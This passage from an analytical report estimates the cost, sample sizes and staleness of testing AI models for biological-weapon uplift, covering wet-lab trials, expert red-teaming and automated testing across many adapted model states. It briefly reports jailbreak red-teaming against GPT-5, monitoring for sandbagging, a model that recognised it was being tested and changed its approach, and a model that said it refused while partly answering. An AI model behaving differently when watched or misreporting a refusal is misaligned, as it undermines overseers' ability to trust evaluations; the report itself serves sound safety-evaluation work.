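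AI developers have mostly tested planning, where participants write a plan or protocol for a biological task, with or without AI, and specialists grade it. OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4 had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and graders scored their answers out of ten for accuracy and completeness. Other trials have been much smaller, and Zhang and colleagues mention some with 8 to 10 people.

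A graded plan reveals more per person than a pass or a fail does. For a comparison of average scores, the number of people needed is roughly:

**people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²**

Two groups of 25 give about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large but plausible for a helpful model. A planning trial costs little, but it measures only whether AI improves what people write. A good plan may still fail if the person carrying it out has never used a pipette. The trial also takes time from the specialists who grade the plans, and they are scarcer than students.

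### How many people a trial needs

Before the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to predict that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They needed about 75 people per group for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large if it exists. They aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

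The tasks were much harder than the pilots had suggested. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group finished all three, so the result depends on the nine people who succeeded. Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the control group's actual success rate. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

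The standard approximation for the number of people needed is:

**people per arm ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

An arm is one group in a trial, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For success rates of 5% and 10%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025. The trial therefore needs about 430 people in each arm, compared with about 76 in the laboratory trial.

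| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 6.6% | 11% | 650 |
| 6.6% | 7% | 62,000 |

The last two rows come from forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed biologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. After learning the trial's result, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the control group stayed at 6.6%, no affordable trial could detect the difference expected for 2026, and detecting the one expected for 2030 would still take 1,300 people. These forecasts may be too low, since AI progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

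A trial of the existing size is better suited to detecting large changes. With 76 people per arm and a 5% success rate in the control group, it could reliably detect a success rate of about 20% in the AI group. METR gives a similar figure, a rise of 15 percentage points, as an example of a future result that would matter for biosecurity policy. Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts that assumed a new trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded. The median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So the differences that would change people's minds most can be detected with the smallest and cheapest trials. A null result is less reassuring, because a trial this small could easily miss a model that doubles a novice's chances.

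The number of people needed also depends on the standard of proof. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. At that level, distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate would require about 730 people per arm, up from 430.

A planner can reduce the number of participants needed by measuring an outcome that more of them achieve. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the control group and 69% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, and about 200 people per arm would be enough to detect a gap of that size reliably. Active Site notes that single tasks and their sub-steps gave a clearer signal than the full sequence, although they are less direct evidence that someone could complete the whole sequence. The Los Alamos pilot suggests that planners could reduce the number further by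 dividing the work into segments and letting everyone attempt each segment, even after failing the one before. In the larger trial, people who had failed at cell culture never got to try producing a virus, so they provided no data on that step.

Choosing tasks that almost nobody can do without AI, as the Los Alamos researchers recommend, also reduces the number of participants needed. If no one in the control group succeeded, about 80 people per arm would be enough to detect a 10% success rate in the AI group. But finding a task that is both hard enough and realistic may require testing candidate tasks on many volunteers first, so part of the saving would go into a larger pilot.

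The Los Alamos researchers would instead set the size of the AI group at about one divided by the chance that a determined attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group needs at least 100 participants. They reason that the study should be able to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 participants would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one such success, and a 95% chance would take about 300.

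### What one more model costs

METR writes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that once participants are there, "adding another AI model for them to use is straightforward". This is true in the sense METR probably intended. People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch between them freely. The organisers made GPT-5 available when it came out about two weeks before the end, and added Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Even if all 77 people had matched that, the model fees at $30 per million tokens would have been about $3,200.

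But the trial then measured the effect of having the whole collection. OpenAI's models accounted for 42% of the tokens, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%, and each person chose their own mixture. Comparing people who preferred Claude with people who preferred Gemini would not separate the models' effects, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues similarly added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through their study, but only 11% of participants used it. The $1.9 million therefore paid for one estimate for a group of models.

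A pooled trial is better for estimating what AI in general makes possible, because a real attacker could also consult several models and check one against another, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But a company can't use it to find out whether its own product has become more dangerous since last month.

A separate estimate for one state needs a separate arm of people who use only that state. The cost of another arm depends on how much of the study's total cost grows with the number of people, but METR's post gives only the total. Paying participants an assumed $20 an hour for their 22,600 hours would cost about $450,000, nearly a quarter of the budget. The costs of bench space, reagents, sequencing and supervision also grow with the number of people.

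| Share of the $1.9 million that grows with the number of people | Extra arm of 77 | Extra arm of 430 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $240,000 | $1.3 million |
| 50% | $480,000 | $2.7 million |
| 75% | $720,000 | $4.0 million |

Even in the cheapest case, an extra arm large enough to distinguish 5% from 10% costs over a million dollars. An arm of 77 participants costs much less but would detect only a large increase.

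Several states can share one control group, since each is compared with people who use only the internet. Testing k states with separate controls takes 2k arms, and sharing reduces this to k + 1. For ten states at 430 people per arm, the total falls from 8,600 people to about 4,700. Enlarging the shared control group reduces the total slightly further, because every comparison uses it. With about 800 people in the control group and 350 in each AI arm, the same ten comparisons need about 4,300 people.

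The saving is limited because every state still needs its own users. Even with a very large control group, telling 5% from 10% would take about 280 people for each state. Sharing a control group also correlates the errors. If the group contains unusually weak participants, all ten states will look more dangerous than they are. Making ten comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the simplest correction tests each comparison at 0.5%, which raises the number of people per arm from 430 to about 730.

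Reusing the control group from 2025 and recruiting only AI users would be cheaper still. Active Site describes its trial as a baseline for later results. The old figures are useful for planning but weaker as a control group, because the search engines, videos and websites that people learn from keep changing, and a new trial may attract different volunteers or use a different laboratory. Any of these could easily account for a difference of five percentage points.

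### Why people cannot simply take part again

Unlike an automated test, a trial trains the people who take part, so they can't serve as novices again when the next model is tested. Someone who has spent 150 hours growing cells and assembling DNA would be excluded by the trial's own entry rule, which allowed at most two weeks of hands-on experience. The trial's 37 half-day sessions add up to more than three and a half working weeks. A second trial with the same people would mostly measure what they had learned in the first. They could still take part in a study of people with some training, but that study would address a different threat and need its own control group.

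Participants are easier to reuse when the tasks are written questions, which is why Zhang and colleagues could move ten people back and forth between the two conditions. But nobody could see the same question twice, and people may get better at using AI with practice. A long programme would need a steady supply of new questions and, eventually, new people.

The guidelines for randomised trials recommend fixing the model's version for the length of a study, because an update halfway through makes the result hard to interpret. But a product like Composer could go through about 270 checkpoints in eight weeks, so the result of a study that long would describe a version the company had replaced well before the last session.

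If the system also stores memories, the participants alter it. Advice it worked out with one person on Monday could help someone else on Tuesday, so their results would no longer be independent. The experimenters could give each participant a separate copy of the same starting state and let each copy learn, but an arm of 77 people would end with 77 different states. They could also switch off learning, but they would then be testing a less capable system than the one customers use.

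### Trials every six months

METR accepts that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every release. It proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later. Companies would keep running benchmarks on each new model, and each trial would check whether the benchmarks were still a good guide. AI companies could jointly fund the trials, or government institutes could run them.

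At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million and require about 300 participants. Staffing would be harder. If four people needed a year to prepare each trial, running two a year would take eight people working in parallel. METR expects preparation to get faster now that the methods exist, but it also expects new work, such as teaching novices to use newer models well and searching hundreds of pages of conversation for bad advice. Analysis would also have to speed up. If results took six months to publish, as they did for the first trial, they would appear after the next trial had begun.

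The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, and METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. But a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A product that updates every five hours could go through about 880 checkpoints between trials, and a trial would test at most one of them.

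METR also suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. New participants would keep joining, and the organisers would observe their performance as new models appeared. They would avoid rebuilding the team and laboratory each time and would always have a current control group. The number of participants would still limit what the trial could measure. A laboratory that took 153 people every eight weeks without a break would handle just under 1,000 a year, enough for one comparison between success rates of 5% and 10%. If new models kept arriving as fast as they did in the summer of 2025, about 19 people would join the AI group between models, so the organisers could follow a trend over the year but learn very little about any single model.

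The Los Alamos researchers agree that running a trial for every release is not viable, and that a single baseline would soon go out of date, since even a change to the user interface could alter how much a system helps. They recommend spending heavily on one or more large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps people and where it misleads them. Experimenters could then turn those cases into automated tasks with text, images and sound. For example, a system might have to explain how to start a machine shown in a photograph without mentioning a red button that isn't there. Repeating such a test each time the system changed would cost only as much as a benchmark run, but the test would cover only the kinds of help and error that came up with the models in the original trial.

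## What does expert red-teaming cost?

A short round of expert red-teaming probably costs a few thousand dollars, far less than a laboratory trial. In April 2026, for example, three biologists from SecureBio spent a total of about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Finding people who can do the work is harder than paying them, because they must repeat most of it each time the system changes.

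### What a campaign involves

An organiser first recruits specialists and checks that it can trust them with the system and whatever they find. One expert is rarely enough, because making a weapon takes knowledge from several fields. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic brought in over a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and synthetic biologists, but only two people tested its chemical weapons capabilities.

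The developer then has to give the red-teamers secure access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguards, such as confidentiality agreements, personnel screening and accounts that expire automatically. Setting these up takes time from the developer's staff, who may have no experience of it.

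The experts spend some time learning how the system responds and what its tools can do before they start probing. They can draw on unpublished work, which is an advantage over a fixed question set. SecureBio's biologists gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to propose experiments. Its plan largely matched what researchers had done in an unpublished study.

Anthropic's experts rate the system's help from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means the system saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated a median score of 2 as a meaningful sign that the model could help with known weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic looked for a 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three.

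Writing up a review can take a while even when nobody has to test a model. On 8 May, METR (2026) posted its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, together with a revised version.

When the organiser tests the same product again after it changes, it can keep the experts, the agreements and the scoring scale. The experts also need less time to learn the system, and much of the write-up can follow the earlier one. But they have to repeat all the probing and scoring, because their assessment of last month's answers may not apply to this month's.

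Anthropic avoided repeating one round of expert tests. Because human tests take longer than automated ones, it ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, then used automated scores to argue that the released model had comparable capabilities. This approach works only if the automated tests would detect differences that matter to the experts.

### Published hours and estimated fees

The estimates below assume a fee of $200 an hour, or $1,600 for an eight-hour day. This is roughly what a leading AI company pays a research scientist in biology, not a published rate for red-teaming. The developer may pay less, because SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs but accepts no funding for other assessments.

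Most of the published hours come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model in August 2025. The 80 hours for Claude Mythos 5.1 are the total for five biologists who each spent 16 hours on a planning exercise, which Anthropic describes in its September 2026 system card.

| Campaign | Experts | Hours | Elapsed time | Estimated fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, biology | 3 | about 22 | up to 8 days | $4,400 |
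| GPT-5, safeguards, by the nonprofit FAR.AI | not stated | 80 | 1 week | $16,000 |
| Mythos 5.1, defence against a crop disease | 5 | 80 | 16 working hours | $16,000 |
| GPT-5, biology safeguards | 19 | about 380 | 10 days | $76,000 |
| GPT-5, all outside red-teaming | over 400 | over 5,000 | not stated | over $1 million |

The last estimate is probably too high, since many of the 400 testers were not scarce specialists. The others are too low for the whole job, because they leave out the organisers and most of the scoring and writing. If that work took twice as long as the conversations, SecureBio's 22 hours would become 66 and cost $13,200.

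Many of these hours also went to testing safeguards rather than measuring capability. The 19 biologists in OpenAI's campaign were looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model past its safeguards. They filed 46 reports, of which three contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a biological weapon. That comes to about 127 hours, or $25,000, for each of the three. A capability test would avoid most of this effort by using a version of the model that almost never refuses.

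SecureBio did not have such a version. OpenAI had switched off the separate biology filters, but the model itself still refused many questions, and two of the three experts struggled to establish how much it knew about their areas of virology. SecureBio therefore learned less about the model's capability from the 22 hours than it could have.

The cost of other campaigns is harder to estimate. Anthropic reports how many experts tested Mythos Preview but not how many hours they worked, and the published figures for government testers are mostly the number of days they had access.

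### Days instead of weeks

The time outside testers get with an unreleased model varies widely. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, reports that METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, three weeks with GPT-5 that summer and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that autumn. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later. The only entry for Google DeepMind is "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

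The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. AISI had 3 business days with Opus 4.6.

These figures fit the complaints about short windows that Axios reported in July 2026, but they don't show a steady decline since early 2025, because a week was already common then. Limits on how fast testers can use a model mainly hinder automated tests, since a virologist typing questions uses few tokens. The short window is the bigger problem for human testers. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun the tests, which reduces both missed dangers and false alarms.

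Sometimes testers have too little time to reach any conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.

Chan told Axios that he thinks testing windows are short because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to keep on good terms with them. A longer window might not be enough if it still comes just before release. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR noted that if it had found significant risks from internal use or theft of the model, the best time to act would already have passed.

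Charnock and colleagues suggest that a minor update might be testable with the most basic level of access, where evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. Many adapted states would count as minor updates, though a long series of them could add up to a large change.

### Why expert time runs out first

Expert-hours are scarcer than money or elapsed time because the experts need both deep knowledge of a dangerous subject and the developer's trust. SecureBio tripled the headcount of its AI team in 2025, but it cannot quickly train another virologist with a decade of laboratory experience.

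Organisers therefore tend to go back to the same people. About half of the 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 had substantial experience of red-teaming earlier OpenAI models. Experience makes experts faster but their scores harder to compare over time. Two of the experts who tested both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview gave the newer model a higher feasibility score on the same scenario. The model may have been better, or the experts may have developed the scenario more skilfully the second time. Experts also tire, which limits how many states of a system each can judge attentively in a week.

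Experts also often disagree. When chemists rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a 0. With so few ratings, replacing one person could reverse the result.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have formally measured how much experts agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of them agreed in 92% of cases, but that level of agreement is easy to reach, and it is guaranteed when a question has only two possible answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.34.

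In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated medical analyses by AI agents with and without extra skills. Their ratings of overall quality differed by 0.67 points on average, while the skills appeared to improve quality by only 0.39 points. The study was small, but a hazard tester comparing an adapted state with its base model would face the same difficulty of measuring a change smaller than the disagreement between raters.

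The rule of thumb for sizing a planning trial can also be used to estimate how many experts such a comparison requires. If experts' ratings of one system have a standard deviation of one point on Anthropic's scale, detecting a one-point difference between two states would take 16 experts per state, and detecting a half-point difference would take 64. At 20 hours each, 64 experts would work 1,280 hours, for $256,000 in fees per state.

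Having the same experts rate both states lowers the number:

**experts needed ≈ 16 × (1 − r) ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²**

If the correlation r between an expert's two ratings is 0.5, detecting a half-point difference takes 32 experts who each rate both states, instead of two panels of 64. But an expert who has just tested one state will remember it when rating the other.

OpenAI limited this problem by having experts compare two models. It recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to judge how useful GPT-5 would be for planning violent attacks. They saw answers from GPT-5 and the older o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's safer 65% of the time, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. An expert's personal strictness largely cancels out in such a comparison because it affects both answers. The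 same method could compare an adapted state with its base model if the developer keeps the base model running. It would show which of the two gives more dangerous help, but not whether either crosses a threshold.

### Automated probing and grading

Automated red-teaming, in which software writes the questions and conducts the conversations, saves the most money when a test needs many conversations. Microsoft tested GPT-5 with more than 70 of its own experts and ran almost a million automated conversations in several weeks. At ten minutes per conversation, people would have needed about 167,000 hours. If each conversation used 5,000 tokens at $5 per million, they would have cost about $25,000 in total, which would pay for 125 hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour.

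Agents can also do some of the work of human participants. Anthropic gave biologists 16 hours each to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Those who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average. The model working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 over five runs, so for this task the agent was a reasonable stand-in for a person with the model. Someone still had to write the detailed rubric and check the grading.

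Model graders reduce that work too, but they depend on their designers' judgement. OpenAI used o1-preview to grade answers to long biology questions, checked it against one trusted biosecurity expert, and adjusted the rubric in response. Given how much the chemists disagreed about Mythos 5.1, a different expert might have led to a different grader.

OpenAI uses a monitor to block dangerous biology answers. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 84% of the answers it should have flagged, and 65% of its flags were correct. It would probably do better on ordinary examples. But a grader with the same error rates would miss about one dangerous answer in six, and experts would have to read many harmless answers to remove the false alarms.

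Graders may also judge severity differently from people. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with human experts on 18 questions about cybersecurity risk. The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the experts' averaged 3.60. A tester could correct for a constant gap, but not for one that changes unpredictably between questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used panels of language models to estimate risks. Their estimates were generally close to human experts' median probabilities, but on one task the models estimated 51–61% where the experts had estimated 30–39%. The experts had considered that task's recorded solving time misleading, which may explain part of the gap.

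Scores can change even when nothing else does. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said that automatic graders sometimes score the same prompt differently but rarely make outright mistakes.

Some errors come from what the software counts. In one of SecureBio's automated protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 said it was refusing in every run but often gave part of the solution anyway. A grader that treated every refusal as a failure would have recorded no capability. When METR tested GPT-5, an automated monitor read 789 runs and found no clear evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. People reading the transcripts noticed that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach. The monitor's finding was not necessarily wrong, because it covered only deliberate underperformance.

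Repeating old findings is the safest part of red-teaming to automate. For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and added new rounds of automated red-teaming. A capability tester could similarly save an expert's best questions and ask them of each new state of the system. This would need almost no expert time, but an expert chooses each follow-up question based on the previous answer. If the system's first answer changes, the saved follow-ups may no longer make sense, and an expert has to take over.

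## What is the bill for many adapted states?

Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, each with its own adapted copy of a product, and tests every copy once a month, for a total of 12,000 tests a year. If each test uses a question set that costs an assumed $20 to run, the yearly bill is about $240,000. If each test is one agentic run at $2,829, the price of the most expensive run on the GAIA benchmark, the bill is about $34 million, and eight runs per test would raise it to about $272 million. A single round of separate laboratory trials for every copy, at $1.9 million each, would cost $1.9 billion.

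Pythia, a family of 16 language models, presented a small version of this problem. Its developer, EleutherAI, released 154 checkpoints of each model, 2,464 in all, so others could study how models change during training. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues warned that evaluating checkpoints could cost more than training the models.

### The bill in dollars

The table below multiplies a low and a high price per test by the number of tests in a year. "Every update" means 1,752 tests per state, one for each new version at the five-hour pace that Jackson and colleagues report for Composer. The prices build on the three previous sections:

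- A question set costs $20 to $960. The high price is the earlier ceiling for 300 questions with an expensive model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found a similar spread in June. An average task in its general index cost $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 with Claude Fable 5, which comes to $12 and $975 for 300 tasks.
- An agentic test costs $2,829 for one run and $22,632 for eight. GAIA measures ordinary abilities, but one pass through AISI's cyber suite costs about as much ($3,550).
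- Expert red-teaming costs $4,400 to $16,000, which pays for 22 to 80 hours at $200 an hour but not for organisers or most of the write-up.
- A human uplift study costs $240,000 if it only adds 77 people to a trial that already has a control group, and $1.9 million if it is a separate trial.

| Test | How often | 10 states | 1,000 states | 100,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Yearly | $200–$9,600 | $20,000–$960,000 | $2 million–$96 million |
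| | Monthly | $2,400–$115,000 | $240,000–$11.5 million | $24 million–$1.2 billion |
| | Every update | $350,000–$17 million | $35 million–$1.7 billion | $3.5 billion–$168 billion |
| Agentic test | Yearly | $28,000–$226,000 | $2.8 million–$23 million | $283 million–$2.3 billion |
| | Monthly | $339,000–$2.7 million | $34 million–$272 million | $3.4 billion–$27 billion |
| | Every update | $50 million–$397 million | $5 billion–$40 billion | $496 billion–$4 trillion |
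| Expert red-teaming | Yearly | $44,000–$160,000 | $4.4 million–$16 million | $440 million–$1.6 billion |
| | Monthly | $528,000–$1.9 million | $53 million–$192 million | $5.3 billion–$19 billion |
| | Every update | $77 million–$280 million | $7.7 billion–$28 billion | $771 billion–$2.8 trillion |
| Human uplift study | Yearly | $2.4 million–$19 million | $240 million–$1.9 billion | $24 billion–$190 billion |
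| | Monthly | $29 million–$228 million | $2.9 billion–$23 billion | $288 billion–$2.3 trillion |
| | Every update | $4.2 billion–$33 billion | $420 billion–$3.3 trillion | $42 trillion–$333 trillion |

Nobody would spend most of the larger amounts in the table, and the largest exceeds the world economy's yearly output. The table is more useful for showing what drives the cost. Moving from monthly tests to a test at every update multiplies the bill by 146, which is more than growing from 10 customers to 1,000 does. A provider can't easily choose how many customers it has, but it can choose how often to test and can release updates less often.

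The table leaves out the fixed cost of building each test. If a company used a $400,000 test like the Virology Capabilities Test on 10 states once a year, construction would cost $40,000 per run, and the run itself would cost $20. With 100,000 states tested monthly, construction falls to 33 cents per run. Even in the example of 1,000 states, building the question set costs more than running it 12,000 times at the low price. That provider should probably worry less about the price of a run than about how soon the questions stop being useful.

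The agentic prices are less certain than they look. Hugging Face gives the $2,829 as a price before caching. The cheapest GAIA run on its list used a different combination of model and scaffold and cost $7.80, which would put 12,000 runs at about $94,000. A tester can't swap the model to get that price, because the test is meant to measure the model customers have.

### The bill in expert-hours

Red-teaming is the only one of the four tests with published expert-hours per system. We assume an expert works 2,000 hours a year, so the four person-years that METR reports for the trial come to roughly 8,000 hours. The low case assumes that an extra arm takes a quarter of that. The figures for automated tests are guesses at how long someone would need to look into odd results or read transcripts.

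| Test | Expert-hours per test | Full-time experts for 10 states, monthly | For 1,000 states | For 100,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 0.1–1 | under 0.1 | 0.6–6 | 60–600 |
| Agentic test | 2–16 | 0.1–1 | 12–96 | 1,200–9,600 |
| Expert red-teaming | 22–80 | 1.3–4.8 | 132–480 | 13,200–48,000 |
| Human uplift study | 2,000–8,000 | 120–480 | 12,000–48,000 | 1.2 million–4.8 million |

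Yearly testing would take a twelfth as many people, and testing at every update 146 times as many.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people qualified to do this work, so the best available comparison is with the size of an expert panel. Parry and colleagues recruited 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for their survey about the laboratory trial. If all 47 red-teamed full time, they could give about 356 states a 22-hour round every month, or 98 states an 80-hour round. If they gave a tenth of their time, which is still generous, they could cover 36 states with 22-hour rounds or 10 with 80-hour rounds.

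Giving 100,000 states even the short round each month would require about 280 times as many people, working full-time, as were on the survey panel, though the field is certainly bigger than that panel. A provider with ten states could plausibly find the one to five experts it needs, but a provider with 1,000 states would compete with every other AI company for specialists.

The uplift studies would also run out of novices. Each round of separate trials for 1,000 states would need 153,000 new ones.

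### How old a result is when it arrives

A provider with unlimited money and experts would still have to wait for the results. If a test takes T days and the state changes every D days, then on the day the test ends:

**age of the result in updates = T ÷ D**

| Test | Time taken | New version every 5 hours | Every day | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | 1 hour | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
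| Expert campaign | 2 weeks | 67 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory trial | 8 weeks | 269 | 56 | 1.9 |

A ratio of 0.2 means a one-in-five chance of an update during the test, if the tester starts at a random moment. A ratio of 67 means that the experts' verdict describes a system the company has already replaced 67 times. The trial's ratio is even higher if T includes the analysis. The 2025 trial's results appeared about six months after its last session, and a product with a new version every five hours could have gone through about 1,130 versions between the start of the trial and the publication of its results.

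The ratio counts updates, not the amount of change. Sixty-seven rounds of light training may alter a system less than one new tool does.

It also describes the result only on the day it arrives, and the provider then relies on that result until the next one is ready. If successive tests start a time I apart, the evidence can be up to (T + I) ÷ D updates old. For a product with a new version every five hours and a monthly test, that is 146 updates for the hour-long benchmark and 213 for the two-week campaign. The benchmark finishes 336 times faster, but if both run monthly, the maximum age of its evidence is only about a third lower. To benefit from a fast test, the provider has to run it often, which raises the bill again.

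Running a benchmark in an hour also requires running many tasks in parallel. In June, the models that Artificial Analysis tested averaged 1.5 to 13.5 minutes per task. At that speed, 300 tasks run one after another would take 7.5 to 67.5 hours, so finishing in one hour would require running 8 to 68 at a time. Testing 1,000 states in the same hour would require running thousands of tasks at once, but a provider that spread the tests evenly over the month would need to run only about 10 to 93 at a time. Each state would still be tested every month, so its results would get no staler.

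### What the states can share

The table of costs treats each test as a separate purchase, but a provider buys several things only once. All its states can use the same tasks, scoring rubrics and simulated networks. They can share human baselines, such as how long a skilled person takes to complete an attack, and they can share a trial's control group. The provider also needs only one careful set of base-model results to compare them with. Separating these costs from the rest gives a more detailed version of the formula:

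**yearly cost = shared costs + number of states × tests per state per year × (restoring + elicitation + runs × price per run)**

Restoring a state means loading its exact weights, memory, skills and tools into a safe test environment. If customers differ only in stored memory, this may involve little more than copying files. A copy with its own weights costs more to test, because published token prices generally reflect many customers sharing one model on the same chips, and a private copy may need its own server during the test. At $2.50 an hour for one H100 chip, the rate in Hugging Face's estimates, a server with eight chips costs $20 an hour, so renting it for an hour would double the price of the $20 question set.

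Tools are harder to restore. An assistant may be connected to the customer's real e-mail and databases, where it would not be sensible to run a cyberattack exercise, so someone has to build stand-ins. If that took two hours of an engineer's time at an assumed $100 an hour, it would add $200 per test. For 1,000 states tested monthly, that would be $2.4 million a year, ten times the bill for the question set. A provider at this scale would have to automate the work, for example by building each stand-in once and updating it only when the customer's tools change.

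Testers can reuse only part of the elicitation work done on the base model. The prompts and scaffold that brought out its best performance are a good starting point, but a copy that has trained for months on one law firm's documents may respond better to different instructions, and its own saved skills may work better than the tester's scaffold. If the tester reuses the old set-up and the score falls, the copy may have become less capable, or the set-up may no longer suit it. McFadyen and colleagues found no single technique that accounted for the gains on every benchmark. Trying three set-ups on every state would raise the cost from $34 million to $102 million.

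If the shared costs are $2.9 million, METR's figure for LAB-Bench, they come to about $240 per test over 12,000 tests. Each test also has its own costs of at least $3,049: $2,829 for one run, $20 for the server and $200 for the stand-ins. These separate costs make up more than nine-tenths of the bill, so it would still be large if every task were free.

Hugging Face argues that companies, academics and auditors waste money by each paying to run the same test on the same model, and that they should publish their detailed results in a common format. Publishing them would help with the base model but do little for adapted states, because no one else has a copy of a particular customer's system or has tested it.

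Sharing lowers costs most for uplift studies. If adding 77 people costs $240,000, testing 1,000 states with a common control group would cost about $242 million per round instead of $1.9 billion. But correcting for false alarms across 1,000 comparisons roughly triples the number of people needed, which raises the cost to about $730 million.

### When the system remembers

Memory makes each attempt longer, because a simple agent sends it to the model again at every step along with the rest of its history. If an agent takes n steps, adds u tokens at each one, and starts with m tokens of memory, then:

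**tokens per attempt = u × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 + m × n**

For an agent with ReproBench's averages of 48 steps and 3.2 million tokens, u is about 2,700. Giving that agent a 50,000-token memory would add 2.4 million tokens, or 75%, but caching reduces the extra cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount for reading from the cache and a 25% premium for writing to it. At those prices, the memory would add about $3 per attempt, or roughly $1,060 for 355 attempts, the size of AISI's cyber suite. Testing 1,000 states monthly would add about $12.7 million a year.

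Memory can also distort the result. Many testers count every token against the budget, including tokens the model has read before. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the agent above would take about 42 steps without the memory and 28 with it. The adapted state might know more than the base model and still score lower because the test stopped it sooner. A fairer test would limit the number of steps or count only new tokens.

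The same applies when a scaffold summarises an agent's history to save space. McFadyen and colleagues triggered summarisation at 130,000 tokens. An agent that starts with 50,000 tokens of memory would reach that point after about 29 steps instead of 48, and might lose a detail it needed.

A bigger problem is that the system may learn during the test, as it could during an uplift study. A solution saved from one attempt could turn one lucky success into five. The test could also leave hazardous material in a product that a customer is still using. The tester therefore has to work on a copy, restore it before every attempt and delete it afterwards. The cyber suite would need 355 restorations per test instead of one. If each takes a minute on the $20-an-hour server, they add about $118 per test, or $1.4 million a year for 1,000 states.

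But an attacker wouldn't reset the system after each failure. Restoring the copy every time measures what the state can do now but not how quickly it could learn to do more. Measuring that takes a series of attempts with the memory left on, and these can't run in parallel. Eight attempts of eight hours each would take 64 hours, so for a product with a new version every five hours, the result would be 12.8 updates old instead of 1.6. Each series gives only one observation of how the system learns, and five series, each from a fresh copy, would take 40 attempts.

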